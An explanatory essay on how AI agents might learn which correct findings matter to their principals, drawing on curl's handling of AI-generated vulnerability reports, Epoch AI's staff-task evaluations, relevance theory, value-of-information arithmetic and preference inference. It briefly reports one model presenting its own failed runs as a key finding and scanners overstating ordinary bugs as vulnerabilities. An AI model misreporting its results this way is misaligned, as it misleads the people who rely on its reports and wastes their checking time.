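# How AI agents can learn which correct findings matter to the people they work for

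## Correct findings the principal does not need

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps and uses tools. People now give agents investigative work, such as reviewing a code change, looking for security holes, or checking a dataset for anything odd. Some of the findings an agent reports may be false. Others are true but of no use to the person who asked, because they concern a risk that person has already accepted, a part of the system nobody asked about, or a defect too small to be worth the time it takes to understand. People seldom write down in advance which findings will be useful, so an agent has to work it out from what it can see or ask.

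The *principal* is the person or organisation that an agent works for and reports its findings to. A *finding* is one claim that the agent reports, such as a bug, a vulnerability, an anomaly or a research result. A finding is *correct* if its factual claim is true, whether or not anyone needs it. It is *relevant* if it would improve a decision the principal faces enough to justify the effort of reading and checking it. Because relevance depends on the principal as well as the facts, the same true statement about the same code can be very useful to one team and useless to another, or stop being useful to the same team within months.

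Most of the measurements come from software security and code review, where there are many findings and someone records what happened to each one. How far the figures apply to other kinds of work is largely a matter of judgment.

### Forty-five reports to curl

curl is an open-source program for transferring data over networks. Its library, libcurl, runs in roughly thirty billion installations. At the end of October 2026 one of its maintainers, Max Dymond, asked to enrol the project in OSS Scanner, a service in which the AI company Anthropic scans important open-source code for security vulnerabilities. On 5 November an automated email announced 45 of them. curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, published an account of what the team made of the batch: Stenberg (2026), *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

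curl grades vulnerabilities as LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or CRITICAL. Anthropic's analysis put one of the 45 at MEDIUM and the other 44 at LOW, and the package also held 23 ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet examined when Stenberg wrote. Each finding came with a reproducer, meaning a script or small program that makes the problem happen, and many came with a proposed fix. The maintainers confirmed five vulnerabilities (11.1%), all at LOW, including the one that had arrived as a MEDIUM. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. One was simply wrong. It had the issue backwards, and the proposed fix would have created the vulnerability that the report described.

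Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed at a real problem. That is very good for bug-finding, and Stenberg said the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". He also wrote that if the findings stayed this trivial, it would be reasonable for curl to reconsider taking part. His complaint was about the findings' importance rather than their accuracy.

The share of relevant findings, though, could be higher or lower than 11%, and nobody has counted. It could be higher because the ordinary bugs were worth something. The team began fixing them (eleven were still open when Stenberg wrote), and if the same 36 had been reported as bugs, some would presumably have been welcome. It could be lower because even the five confirmed vulnerabilities may not have been worth the effort of handling. Stenberg reports that the project has discussed dismissing every LOW issue outright.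 It hasn't done so because of the CVE programme, the international system that gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier. If curl declines to issue an identifier for a true vulnerability, somebody else will. The batch does show a wide gap between describing the code accurately and knowing what this team would want to treat as a security problem.

A year earlier, curl's problem with AI was that people were reporting vulnerabilities a language model had made up. At the start of 2026, according to Heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, Stenberg was still complaining of "shitty reports", and the project closed its bug bounty. That problem has nearly gone. Stenberg dates the change to spring 2026 and now declines to call the reports "slop", because he finds them typically accurate, though much too long. He calls the current challenge "much harder: high volume, high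 quality".

Accurate reports are harder to deal with than invented ones because there is no quick test for whether they matter. Anyone who can build curl can check whether the function a report names exists or the crash it describes happens, without knowing anything about the project's aims. Reproducers make that check even easier, and with current models a reporter can produce one with "a prompt or two". But a reproducer proves only that the problem can happen. A maintainer still has to work out, case by case, whether any user would ever set curl up that way and what an attacker would gain if one did. Nearly all reports now pass the first check, so the work has shifted to these judgments.

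Stenberg reports that about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026 turned out to be ordinary bugs, against 80% in the scanner's batch. He writes that all of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months involved AI to some extent, so the comparison is roughly between a service that sends everything it finds and individuals who used AI and then chose what to send. The individuals' lower share of ordinary bugs may be due to filtering, but Stenberg publishes nothing that would test this, and he remarks that human reporters are also poor at telling bugs from vulnerabilities.

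Stenberg also notes that curl was raising its bar for a LOW rating over the same period. It more often recorded issues that seemed too far-fetched as ordinary bugs, so some of the difference between 43% and 80% comes from the stricter standard, though his figures don't show how much.

A changing standard makes it harder for an agent to learn which findings matter. The curl team has some basic guidelines on severity, but it often decides a case by looking at how it judged recent ones. An agent that had studied every past curl advisory would have learned a standard that the team was abandoning. The reports themselves helped raise that standard. Stenberg is refusing more claims on the ground that they hurt no actual user, and he presents this as a response to a volume of reports the project can't sustain. Marginal findings therefore become less valuable as agents send more of them.

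### Wrong priority, wrong threat model, wrong scope

A correct finding can be unneeded by the principal for different reasons, and it helps to distinguish them because the agent lacked different knowledge in each case.

The simplest case is a finding with the wrong priority. It concerns the right code and a kind of failure the principal cares about, but it matters less than the principal's other work. Many recent curl reports describe long sequences of calls, or combinations of options, that do something unexpected but that real applications are unlikely to use. In others, the unexpected result occurs every time, so any developer who wrote such a program would notice immediately. The curl project may well fix these, but Stenberg objects to treating them as security emergencies because that protects nobody.

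A correct finding can also fall outside a system's *threat model*, which is a statement of what the system protects, against whom, and which attacks or failures it does not try to prevent. A curl report from December 2025 is an example. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which can use a wildcard such as `*.example.com` to cover a whole family of names. curl's matching function accepted such a certificate for `.example.com`, a name that begins with a dot, although the two do not match under the specification. The maintainers agreed that this was a bug, fixed it on 8 December and added tests, but they would not call it a vulnerability. A name that begins with a dot is illegal in the internet's naming system, so curl can generally reach such an address only if someone has edited the list of hosts on the victim's own machine. An attacker with that much access has already got past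 the point that curl is meant to defend.

The reporter took the case to MITRE, which settles disputes over CVE identifiers. In June 2026 MITRE sided with curl and accepted its reasoning that the attack needs a local attacker who already holds privileges. The ruling has some relevance beyond this bug because tired maintainers have an obvious motive to give low grades to the reports they receive, and here an outside body looked at the same facts and agreed with them. However, this is only one case. It also shows that the categories overlap, because Stenberg's argument relied as much on how unlikely the whole chain of events was as on who the attacker would have to be.

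*Scope* is the part of the world, code or question that the principal wants examined, and a finding can be true and serious but fall outside it. In May 2026, curl received the results of an earlier scan by Anthropic's Mythos model. According to Stenberg (2026) in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the analysis covered 178,000 lines of code in the two directories that hold the command-line tool and the library. If an agent with that assignment had reported a real error in a script that builds the project's website, the finding would have been correct but outside the scope of the scan.

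Scope is usually the easiest of these to get right, because the request tends to state it, at least roughly. A threat model may be written down, as the Linux kernel's now is, or it may be known mostly to a few maintainers and reflected in their past decisions. Priorities are the worst documented, because they depend on what else the principal has to deal with that week. An agent can learn one of these and still lack the others. For example, an agent that understood curl's threat model perfectly could still report remote attacks that depend on settings no one uses.

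An agent should not discard every finding that looks improbable, because some are serious flaws. On 15 September 2026, before curl had enrolled, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the same scanner, OSS Scanner, to find and report one in how curl handles uploads over HTTP/2, a protocol that carries many transfers over one connection. If a malicious server broke off an upload in a particular way, curl kept a pointer to memory it had already released. The server could then get its own data into that memory, and curl might run code of the server's choosing.

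The attack works only if many conditions hold. The victim has to upload about 135 kilobytes to the hostile server, and the attacker has to know the victim's processor type. Memory has to fill up in a specific order that differs between versions of Linux, and the attacker's code has to fit in about 23 bytes. Stenberg rates the chance of success as slim and expects most attempts to end in a crash. On paper, this attack is at least as contrived as the dot at the front of a hostname.

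Yet the team confirmed the finding within hours and graded it HIGH, a level it had used only twice since 2021. It cut the release cycle from eight weeks to six and shipped the fix on 14 October, along with fixes for 21 less severe vulnerabilities. The difference was that a remote server could attempt this attack without any prior access to the victim's machine, and could take control of the program if it succeeded. The finding was relevant in the sense given earlier, because it changed the team's decision about when to release. If curl had stopped considering AI-assisted reports in the summer, it would have missed this one. An agent that learned from November's verdicts only to send less, or to send nothing with a long list of conditions attached, might also have failed to report it.

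### Outside security

Evidence from other fields is thinner, and it comes from people grading whole pieces of work rather than counting individual findings. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has been testing leading models on its own staff's tasks. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. One weakness in the research tasks was that models struggled to pick out the key findings. This closely resembles the curl case, because when a research assistant hands over a dozen true observations and the one that matters is ninth, the principal still has to sort through them.

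In an earlier round, published in October, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model had its own workspace and about the same background material as a new employee, but only one attempt per task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models did best on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and fell short on tasks that needed broader judgment, such as designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

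In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the items on which Epoch would have assessed a human employee. In the design task, Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's house style, but it produced a chart so crowded with information that it failed to communicate. An Epoch designer given the task drew a clean and simple one. They describe the fault in Fable 5.1's chart as clutter, not error. The samples showed the principal's preference without stating it, and the model did not act on it, so giving an agent context evidently does not ensure that the agent will use it.

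Another of their examples looks similar but is mainly a failure of correctness. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the length limit for their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The empty runs were real, but the conclusion was false, and knowing more about Epoch's priorities would not have corrected it.

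These studies show that the difficulty also arises outside vulnerability hunting, but not how large it is there. The 65% score combines relevance with every other quality that Epoch looks for, and a single organisation wrote the tasks and judged the results. There is no figure from research or data analysis to compare with curl's five in 45.

### Cheap finding, expensive checking

Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology has. A search that was too expensive to run last year can now be run every week. The time a person needs to decide whether a result matters has not fallen in the same way, and at curl it may have risen, because the reports now run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves. In a guide for people who report vulnerabilities, Stenberg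 describes an almost unlimited supply of researchers and a handful of overloaded maintainers.

Once a team is receiving as many reports as it can check, extra findings that are correct but unsorted do harm, because they make the team less likely to read the ones that matter. Say a team can spend 40 hours a week on incoming reports and each takes two hours to judge, so it can judge 20. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. If 20 reports arrive, the team reads them all. If 40 arrive unsorted, each has a one in two chance of being read that week, and if 400 arrive, the chance is one in twenty. The team gets no more value from 400 reports than from 40, since it still reads 20 of about the same quality, but the one report that should have changed the release date is now likely to sit in the queue.

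The average quality of findings may not hold steady either. According to the report from the Mythos scan, curl is among the most heavily tested C programs in existence. Further searching in such thoroughly searched code will probably turn up mostly remote and minor problems. The November batch fits that pattern, but the September flaw is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

curl's own conduct during 2026 is the best evidence that checking has become the scarce resource. The maintainers took no vulnerability reports at all in July. Stenberg calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while and describes what the team did with the time: it reviewed features that had been waiting in the queue, returned to neglected parts of the code and filled gaps in the documentation. That work is a fair picture of what each report had been costing. Whether attackers gained anything from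 the pause he could not yet say. From 26 October the project went further and asked reporters to file LOW and MEDIUM issues in public, partly in the hope that outsiders would share the labour of assessing them. He concedes that this gives attackers a slightly longer window. A project that cares a great deal about security accepted some extra risk in exchange for help with reading.

These findings also create work for people other than the principal who receives them. Each time curl publishes a vulnerability, security teams have to look into it, and many of them install an update. Because billions of copies of curl are in use, even a trivial entry creates a lot of work. Stenberg gives this as one reason to refuse identifiers to problems that will never occur in practice.

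AI may also make findings easier to check, and in part it already has. Reports now come with reproducers and draft patches that maintainers or skilled reporters used to have to write. But this mostly helps establish whether a finding is correct. A second model can rerun every reproducer on the first model's list and confirm every crash. If it has no more information than the first about which users curl's maintainers are trying to protect, and from whom, it will still pass along the same 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities.

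## What a finding is worth to the person who receives it

People judge what others tell them by whether it is true and whether it was worth saying. The philosopher Paul Grice separated these standards in 1975, in a set of maxims that speakers mostly follow in ordinary conversation. Under the maxim of quality, speakers avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack evidence for. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant". A reviewer who lists forty defects that nobody needed to hear about breaks the maxim of relation, even if every defect is real.

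Grice largely left open what relevance consists of, as Warstadt, Agha and Franke note in *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* (2026). It clearly depends partly on what the listener wants the information for. Someone whose watch reads 3:08 will probably tell a stranger that it is 3:10. In *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber argue that people round so that hearers can draw the conclusions they care about with the least effort. But if the stranger is setting a watch, people give the exact minute.

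### Beliefs and actions

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, combined the maxims of truthfulness and relevance in one model of a speaker. In the model, truthfulness means improving the listener's beliefs, and relevance means improving the listener's actions. To test it, they needed a game in which statements could be true but useless, or useful but false.

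In the game, a guide helps tourists who each pick one mushroom from a patch of three. A mushroom's score is the value of its colour plus the value of its pattern. In one version, green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth +1, a solid cap 0 and stripes −1. Only the guide knows these values. The guide may make one statement about one feature, such as "Spots are +1".

Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, set out the equations. A true statement scores +1 for truthfulness and a false one −1. Relevance takes three steps to work out. The tourist discards every possible set of values that the statement contradicts, then estimates each mushroom's score by averaging over the sets that remain. The tourist then picks a mushroom, with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of β times its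 estimated score, so a higher β means a more reliable choice. Relevance is the true score of the tourist's pick, averaged over those probabilities. The guide combines the two aims using a weight λ between 0 and 1:

combined utility = λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × truthfulness

Suppose the patch holds a red spotted mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). With β set to 3, the equations give these results:

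| Guide's statement | True? | Tourist's average score | Gain over silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (silence) | – | −0.67 | – |
| "Green is +2" | yes | −0.67 | 0 |
| "Red is 0" | yes | −0.67 | 0 |
| "Spots are +1" | yes | 0.77 | 1.44 |
| "Spots are +2" | no | 0.99 | 1.65 |

The statement about green is useless because the patch has no green mushroom. The one about red is useless because a tourist who knows nothing already guesses zero on average. All three statements are true, though, so they get the same score for truthfulness. A guide who cared only about truth would have no reason to prefer the useful one, just as an agent rewarded only for correct findings has no reason to prefer useful findings.

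Sumers and his co-authors ran two experiments with people as guides. In one, participants chose freely among 30 possible statements, and they pursued both truth and relevance rather than either alone. In the other, the two aims conflicted, and participants chose whether to make a statement or stay silent. They made a graded trade-off rather than always putting the same aim first. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, a formalised version of the model on Hawkins's website, lists the fitted values of λ. Without special instructions, λ was 0.55 when people chose freely and 0.75 when the aims conflicted. Emphasising truth lowered these figures to 0.35 and 0.15, and emphasising relevance raised them to 0.85 and 0.90.

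People will therefore say something false if it helps the listener enough. An agent reporting findings should not copy them. Calling an ordinary bug a vulnerability is like saying "Spots are +2", because both direct attention to something real by overstating it, whether or not anyone intends to. The tourist in the game never checks the claim, but a maintainer has to, and the overstatement makes checking take longer. For findings, it works better to require truth than to trade it off against usefulness.

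When Liu and colleagues gave the game to language models in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo came close to this policy. Prompted to reason first, without being told to favour either aim, it did not endorse false statements however useful they were, and it endorsed true ones more readily the more they would help. So a model that is now two generations old could already select true statements by relevance. However, the prompt spelled out the listener's choice and what each option was worth, information that curl's scanner probably lacked.

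### The value of information

Decision analysts have a general measure of how much a piece of knowledge helps a choice, which Ronald Howard set out in 1966 as the *value of information*. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes it as the benefit of learning how some uncertainty turns out before choosing. Let U(a) be how well an action a turns out for the principal. Then:

value of information = E[ maxₐ E(U(a) | finding) ] − maxₐ E(U(a))

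E means the average over whatever is still uncertain, and maxₐ means taking the best available action. The first term is the average result if the principal looks before choosing, and the second is the result of choosing without looking. Before costs, the difference is never negative, because the principal can always ignore what the search found.

This formula gives the value of a search before its result is known. Once a finding is known, its value is the expected result of the action the principal now prefers minus the expected result of the action they would otherwise have taken, with both expectations calculated using the finding. If the finding doesn't change the principal's choice, this difference is zero, and the time the principal spent reading the finding makes its net value negative.

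A lecture in the University of Illinois' *Techniques for Engineering Decisions* describes an investor whose best policy is to buy a high-risk stock. An expert who is never wrong predicts that the market will rise, and the investor buys the stock they would have bought anyway. The forecast was worth nothing to this investor, but the expert might still have been worth hiring, since a forecast of a fall could have changed the purchase. Similarly, a security scan can be worth commissioning even if every finding it returns turns out to be useless, but that does not make those findings worth sending.

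The same logic applies to a software team. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack would take the team 100 hours to deal with, and an emergency release that prevents it would take 10. If the team puts the chance of an attack at 5%, waiting takes 5 hours on average, so the team waits. A true finding that raises the estimate to 8% is worth nothing, because waiting still takes less time on average (8 hours against 10). A finding that raises it to 30% makes the emergency release the better choice and saves 20 hours on average.

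Measuring a finding's value in average hours assumes that the principal is neutral about risk, and few people are when the worst case is bad enough. An alternative measure is the buying price, the most the principal should pay to learn the answer. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against comparing information by expected gain in utility when attitude to risk matters. A team that would pay well over the average loss to avoid one disastrous flaw should place a correspondingly higher value on warnings of such flaws.

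### When to report

An agent deciding whether to send a finding usually doesn't know how the principal will judge it. Suppose there is a chance p that the issue is serious and worth v to the principal, a chance q that it is minor and worth b, and otherwise it is worth nothing. Checking costs c whatever the outcome. If the agent stays silent, the principal gains and spends nothing. If it reports, the average gain is p·v + q·b and the cost is c. The agent should therefore report when

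p·v + q·b > c

Here v and b are the principal's gains minus what the principal spends on the fix, and the rule assumes that the check gives the right result.

Of the 45 findings sent to curl in the November batch, 5 were confirmed vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs, so p is 0.11 and q is 0.8. Nobody has published the other quantities, so the values here are invented: a vulnerability is worth 20 hours to the project, a bug is worth 1 hour, and a report takes 3 hours to check. With these values, the average report is worth 3.02 hours and takes 3 to check. The team spends 135 hours checking the whole batch and gains 136, so it barely breaks even.

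If checking takes 4 hours per report instead, the same 45 reports take 180 hours to check and the team loses 44 hours, about a week of one person's work. For the team to break even at 4 hours per report, 16% of the reports would have to be vulnerabilities, with the share of ordinary bugs unchanged.

The result is just as sensitive to the maintainers' verdicts. If they had ruled one of the five vulnerabilities an ordinary bug, the gain at the original 3 hours would have fallen to 117 hours, for a net loss of 18. Valuing each vulnerability at 20 hours is also generous, since the project had discussed dismissing every issue of that grade. With realistic numbers, the batch might have come out well ahead or well behind, and the published record isn't enough to tell which.

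Averages over a batch also hide what the agent most needs to know, which is what to do with each finding. The rule can be rearranged to give the smallest chance of seriousness that justifies a report:

p > (c − q·b) / v

Suppose a finding takes 3 hours to check and the chance of a minor bug stays the same. If the finding would be worth 20 hours if serious, it needs an 11% chance of being serious to be worth reporting, but if it would be worth 200 hours, a 1.1% chance is enough. September's HTTP/2 flaw could do so much harm that it was worth reporting even if an agent doubted that curl's maintainers would take it seriously.

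The value c that the principal gives up to check a finding depends partly on how the agent presents it. If a maintainer can assess a plainly labelled bug in half an hour, a bug worth one hour is worth sending. The same bug is not worth sending if the agent presents it as a vulnerability and the maintainer needs 3 hours to assess it. The principal also gives up more when the time could have gone to more valuable work. If 3 hours of other work would have gained 6 hours, c is 6 hours for a 3-hour check.

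### Surprise as a rival measure

Researchers in data mining, the automated search for patterns in databases, faced a version of this problem in the 1990s, when their programs produced too many valid patterns, most of no interest to the user. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin (1995), in *On Subjective Measures of Interestingness in Knowledge Discovery*, argued that statistical strength could not identify the interesting patterns, because interest depends on the user. They wrote that a pattern may interest users because they can act on it or because they did not expect it.

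Their example is a department head reading students' course evaluations. If only 8% of a class responds, instead of the usual 60% to 90%, the head will be surprised but can do nothing about it. If a professor who always gets high ratings gets them again, nobody is surprised, but the head can now nominate that professor for a teaching award. They conclude that surprise and usefulness are generally independent, though they suspect that most surprising patterns are also useful and most useful ones are also surprising.

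The paper defines surprise by how far a pattern moves the user's beliefs. For each belief, it divides the change in probability by the earlier probability, then adds up the results. Suppose a department head is 85% confident that instructors generally get better ratings than their courses. A new evaluation that fits this belief raises the confidence to 89% and scores about 0.05. One that contradicts it lowers the confidence to 79% and scores about 0.07 (the paper prints 0.076). The paper leaves usefulness to future research.

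Tijl De Bie developed the idea further in *Maximum entropy models and subjective interestingness* (2010) and later work. His method represents what the user already knows as a probability distribution that includes the user's stated beliefs and otherwise assumes as little as possible. A pattern's information content is the negative logarithm of its probability under that distribution. A pattern with a probability of one half carries one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand carries about ten. *Mining Subjectively Interesting Attributed Subgraphs* (2019) applies the method to networks and weighs information content against the length of the pattern's description, so a long report scores lower than a short one with the same content.

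The surprise-based and decision-based accounts disagree when a large change in belief affects little or a small change affects a lot. In the emergency-release example, the finding that raised the chance of attack from 5% to 8% changed no decision, so it was worth nothing. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin's formula still scores it 0.6, far higher than either course evaluation. If all the hours at stake in that example were multiplied by a thousand, the finding that led to a release would be worth 20,000 hours instead of 20, but its surprise would be the same. Description length also differs from the time needed to check a claim, since a one-line claim about the order in which memory fills up can take days to verify.

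Surprise has the advantage of requiring no list of the principal's possible actions and what each is worth. Warstadt and colleagues set decision-based measures aside partly for this reason. They asked 279 people to judge how likely the answer to a yes-or-no question was to be "yes", before and after reading a reply, and to rate the reply's relevance. The best predictor of the ratings was the Bayes factor, which compares how likely the reply would be if the answer were "yes" with how likely it would be if the answer were "no". Change in belief did not fully explain the ratings, because some participants gave high ratings to replies that had left their own beliefs unchanged. The participants were also reading short invented dialogues and had nothing to decide, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a principal with a release to ship would find relevant.

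Beliefs are also hard to specify. *A Subjective Interestingness measure for Business Intelligence explorations* (2019) says the difficulty with De Bie's framework is defining what each user believes about every possible pattern, and how those beliefs should change as the user explores. Current work has not settled whether to judge a finding by its effect on beliefs or on decisions. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) sets the goal of delivering "verified, decision-relevant truths" as fast as limited attention allows, but it measures success by how much the receiver's beliefs improve. For a principal with identifiable decisions, decision value is the better target. A measure of surprise is still useful for leaving out what the principal already knows, since a known fact can rarely change a decision.

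### Findings that matter later or together

One difficulty with the decision account is that findings can be valuable together but have no value when each is assessed alone. In the emergency-release example, suppose two independent findings would each raise the chance of an attack from 5% to 8%. With only one of them, the team would still wait. Together they raise the chance to about 12.6%, which makes the emergency release worth 2.6 hours more than waiting. An agent that tested each finding separately would discard both.

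*Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) reports a related failure among groups of language models that make a decision from pooled facts. Individual members held the facts favouring the right option, while several members held the same misleading facts favouring a wrong one. When a filter kept the facts that bore on the decision criteria, the groups were less accurate than with the baseline method, by 23 percentage points with Qwen models and 31 with Llama models. The filter used perfect labels, so mistakes about relevance did not cause the difference. The misleading facts were relevant too, and the filter kept them in place of some facts that favoured the right option. The paper uses "relevant" in a weaker sense than this reference does, to mean only that a fact is on the right subject. The result still shows why an agent should estimate the value of a set of findings as well as the value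 of each one.

Some findings matter only for a later decision. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, simulated this with an earlier version of the mushroom game that used coloured shapes. A speaker who chose true statements at random earned the listener an average of 0.54 points per choice. A speaker who aimed to improve the listener's immediate choice among three objects raised that average to 1.28, but only 36% of its statements were true. In other choices, its listener averaged 0.52, slightly worse than with random truths. When the speaker considered all nine objects the listener might meet, 53% of its statements were true and the listener averaged 0.95 across the possible choices. When that speaker always picked the best available statement, all its statements were true and the listener's average rose to 1.28.

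In this simulation, planning for more of the listener's decisions also made the speaker more truthful. The simulation is simplified, because the speaker knows every choice the listener could face, while an agent working for a real team would have to guess. Still, the result suggests that an agent should judge a finding's value by the decisions a principal is likely to face in the coming months as well as the current one. A weakness in a module that the team plans to expose to the internet next year may be worth reporting now, even though it doesn't affect the current release.

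People may care about knowledge for its own sake as well as for its practical use, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* notes. A historian or an astronomer may have no decision that a finding would improve, unless deciding what to believe or study next counts as one. Decision value is a less suitable measure for such people, and an agent would do better to ask what they are curious about.

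The most practical objection is that principals often can't say what their decisions are, let alone put numbers on them. Richard de Neufville, who teaches engineering systems at MIT, tells students in *Information Collection* to be sceptical of detailed value-of-information calculations, because they rest on too many assumptions to be accurate even when the mathematics is right. He recommends calculating an upper bound instead, the value of perfect information. In the emergency-release example, a team that knew for certain whether an attack was coming would spend 10 hours on an emergency release only in the 5% of cases that needed one, for an average of half an hour. Without that knowledge it loses 5 hours on average, so perfect information is worth 4.5 hours. If the scan affects only this decision, it is not worth running if its results take longer than that to read. The team can work this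 out without guessing what the scan would find.

An upper bound helps only with decisions the principal already knows about, but sometimes the finding creates the decision. Before the September report arrived, nobody at curl was considering a shorter release cycle because of HTTP/2 uploads. An agent that checked its findings against a list of pending decisions would have found no match.

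## Inferring priorities from documents, code and past requests

Principals seldom give an agent a list of their decisions, even the ones they know about. The agent usually gets a short request and access to material that people produced for other purposes, such as documentation, configuration files, tests, change history and earlier requests. It can read this material before it reports anything, without taking up the principal's time. But nearly every piece of it fits more than one interpretation of what the principal wants, so the agent has to weigh the interpretations against each other.

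### Updating on traces

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. Let H be a hypothesis about the principal's priorities. A trace changes the odds of H according to how much likelier the trace is if H is true than if it is false:

odds of H after = odds of H before × P(trace | H) / P(trace | not H)

Suppose an agent is about to review a file-sharing program and doesn't know whether its developers care only about remote attackers or also about attacks by other users of the same machine. It starts by giving each possibility a 50% chance, a figure invented for this example. It then finds a security page that lists only attacks over the network, and later an old request from the lead developer to check the permissions on temporary files.

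| Trace | Chance if H is true | Chance if H is false | Odds of H | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Security page lists only network attacks | 40% | 10% | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Request to check file permissions | 15% | 30% | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |

The security page is four times as likely if H is true as if it is false, so it raises the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.8. The request is half as likely if H is true, so it lowers the probability to 0.67.

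Whether the agent should report a finding still depends on the stakes. Suppose it has found a flaw that only another user of the same machine could exploit. The flaw takes 3 hours to check and is worth 20 hours if the developers care about local attackers, but nothing otherwise. By the rule in the previous section, the agent should report it if the chance that they care is above 15%. That chance was 50% at the start, 20% after the security page and 33% after the request, so the agent should have reported the flaw at every stage. Another trace as strong as the security page would lower the chance to 11%, and the agent should then not report the flaw.

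The new trace would have to be independent, though. If a developer had pasted the security page's list into the README file, an agent that counted both would multiply the odds by four twice and raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.94 based on one person's sentence.

### What behaviour reveals

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the general theory of how to obtain percentages like those in the table. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores outcomes, and looks for behaviour that earns a high score. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the inverse problem as inferring the reward function from the behaviour. This requires a model of how people act on what they want. A common one treats people as noisily rational, meaning that they usually pick the better option, and do so more reliably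 when the difference is large. The tourist in the mushroom game chose this way.

An agent often sees only the result of people's work. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, showed that a single snapshot can still reveal preferences. In their example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is intact although Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and few ways of walking around would have left it intact unless she was avoiding it. Their algorithm scores each candidate reward function by adding up the probabilities of all the histories that would have ended in the observed state:

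P(state | reward) = sum of P(history | reward) over every history that ends in that state

In small grid worlds, the robot spared the vase and also inferred tasks that nobody had set, such as harvesting apples after seeing two in a basket. It failed to learn that the vase mattered when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, because the vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The same caution applies to code. If a heavily used module has gone ten years without an outside dependency, its developers probably want it that way, but a lack of security fixes in a module nobody uses is weak evidence of their priorities.

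The algorithm's estimate of how long Alice had been acting also affected what it learned. When the estimate was too long, it still learned what to avoid, since a vase that survives longer is better evidence of care. But it got worse at learning tasks, because someone who picks only two apples in a hundred steps can't want apples much. The method also requires the robot to know how its world works, so that it can distinguish what people did from what would have happened anyway. Similarly, in a repository, a setting that a developer changed is much better evidence of their priorities than one that came with the template. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced some of the method's hand-built parts with learned ones and recovered skills in simulated robots from a single state.

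Written instructions are also behaviour, and they call for the same treatment. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a stated objective is evidence about what its author wants, to be read in the context the author had in mind. Their formula makes a stated objective likely to the extent that following it would have worked well in that context:

P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the intended setting)

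Here β measures how well the author writes objectives. Suppose a team wrote "ignore crashes" when its program ran only on the user's own desktop. "Ignore crashes that affect only the person who caused them" would have produced the same behaviour then, so an agent can't tell from the old instruction which of the two the team meant. Once the program runs on a shared server, the difference matters a great deal.

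Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors tested the idea on a robot whose designer had planned for grass and dirt but not for lava. A robot that took its objective literally drove into the lava. One that treated the objective as evidence had no information about lava, so it planned for the worst case and usually avoided it. But such a robot also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. For an agent reporting findings, it also isn't obvious whether silence or a report is the cautious choice.

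### Preferences and mistakes

A team that has left a known weakness unfixed for a year may not care about it, or may care but have been short of staff. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an agent cannot distinguish between such explanations from behaviour alone, however much it observes.

Suppose we model a person as a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias and lapse). Any reward function can then be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour, such as one that ignores the reward and always acts that way. So an observer who knows nothing about the planner can't rule out any reward function.

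Their main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Any pair that explains the behaviour also generates it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a few extra lines turn a description of the behaviour into an empty explanation, such as "this person wants nothing and just acts this way" or "this person wants to take exactly the actions they took", so these explanations are among the simplest available. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost no length. The explanation that a team wants secure code and pursues it sensibly is about as simple as the explanation that it wants insecure code and reliably does the opposite of what it wants.

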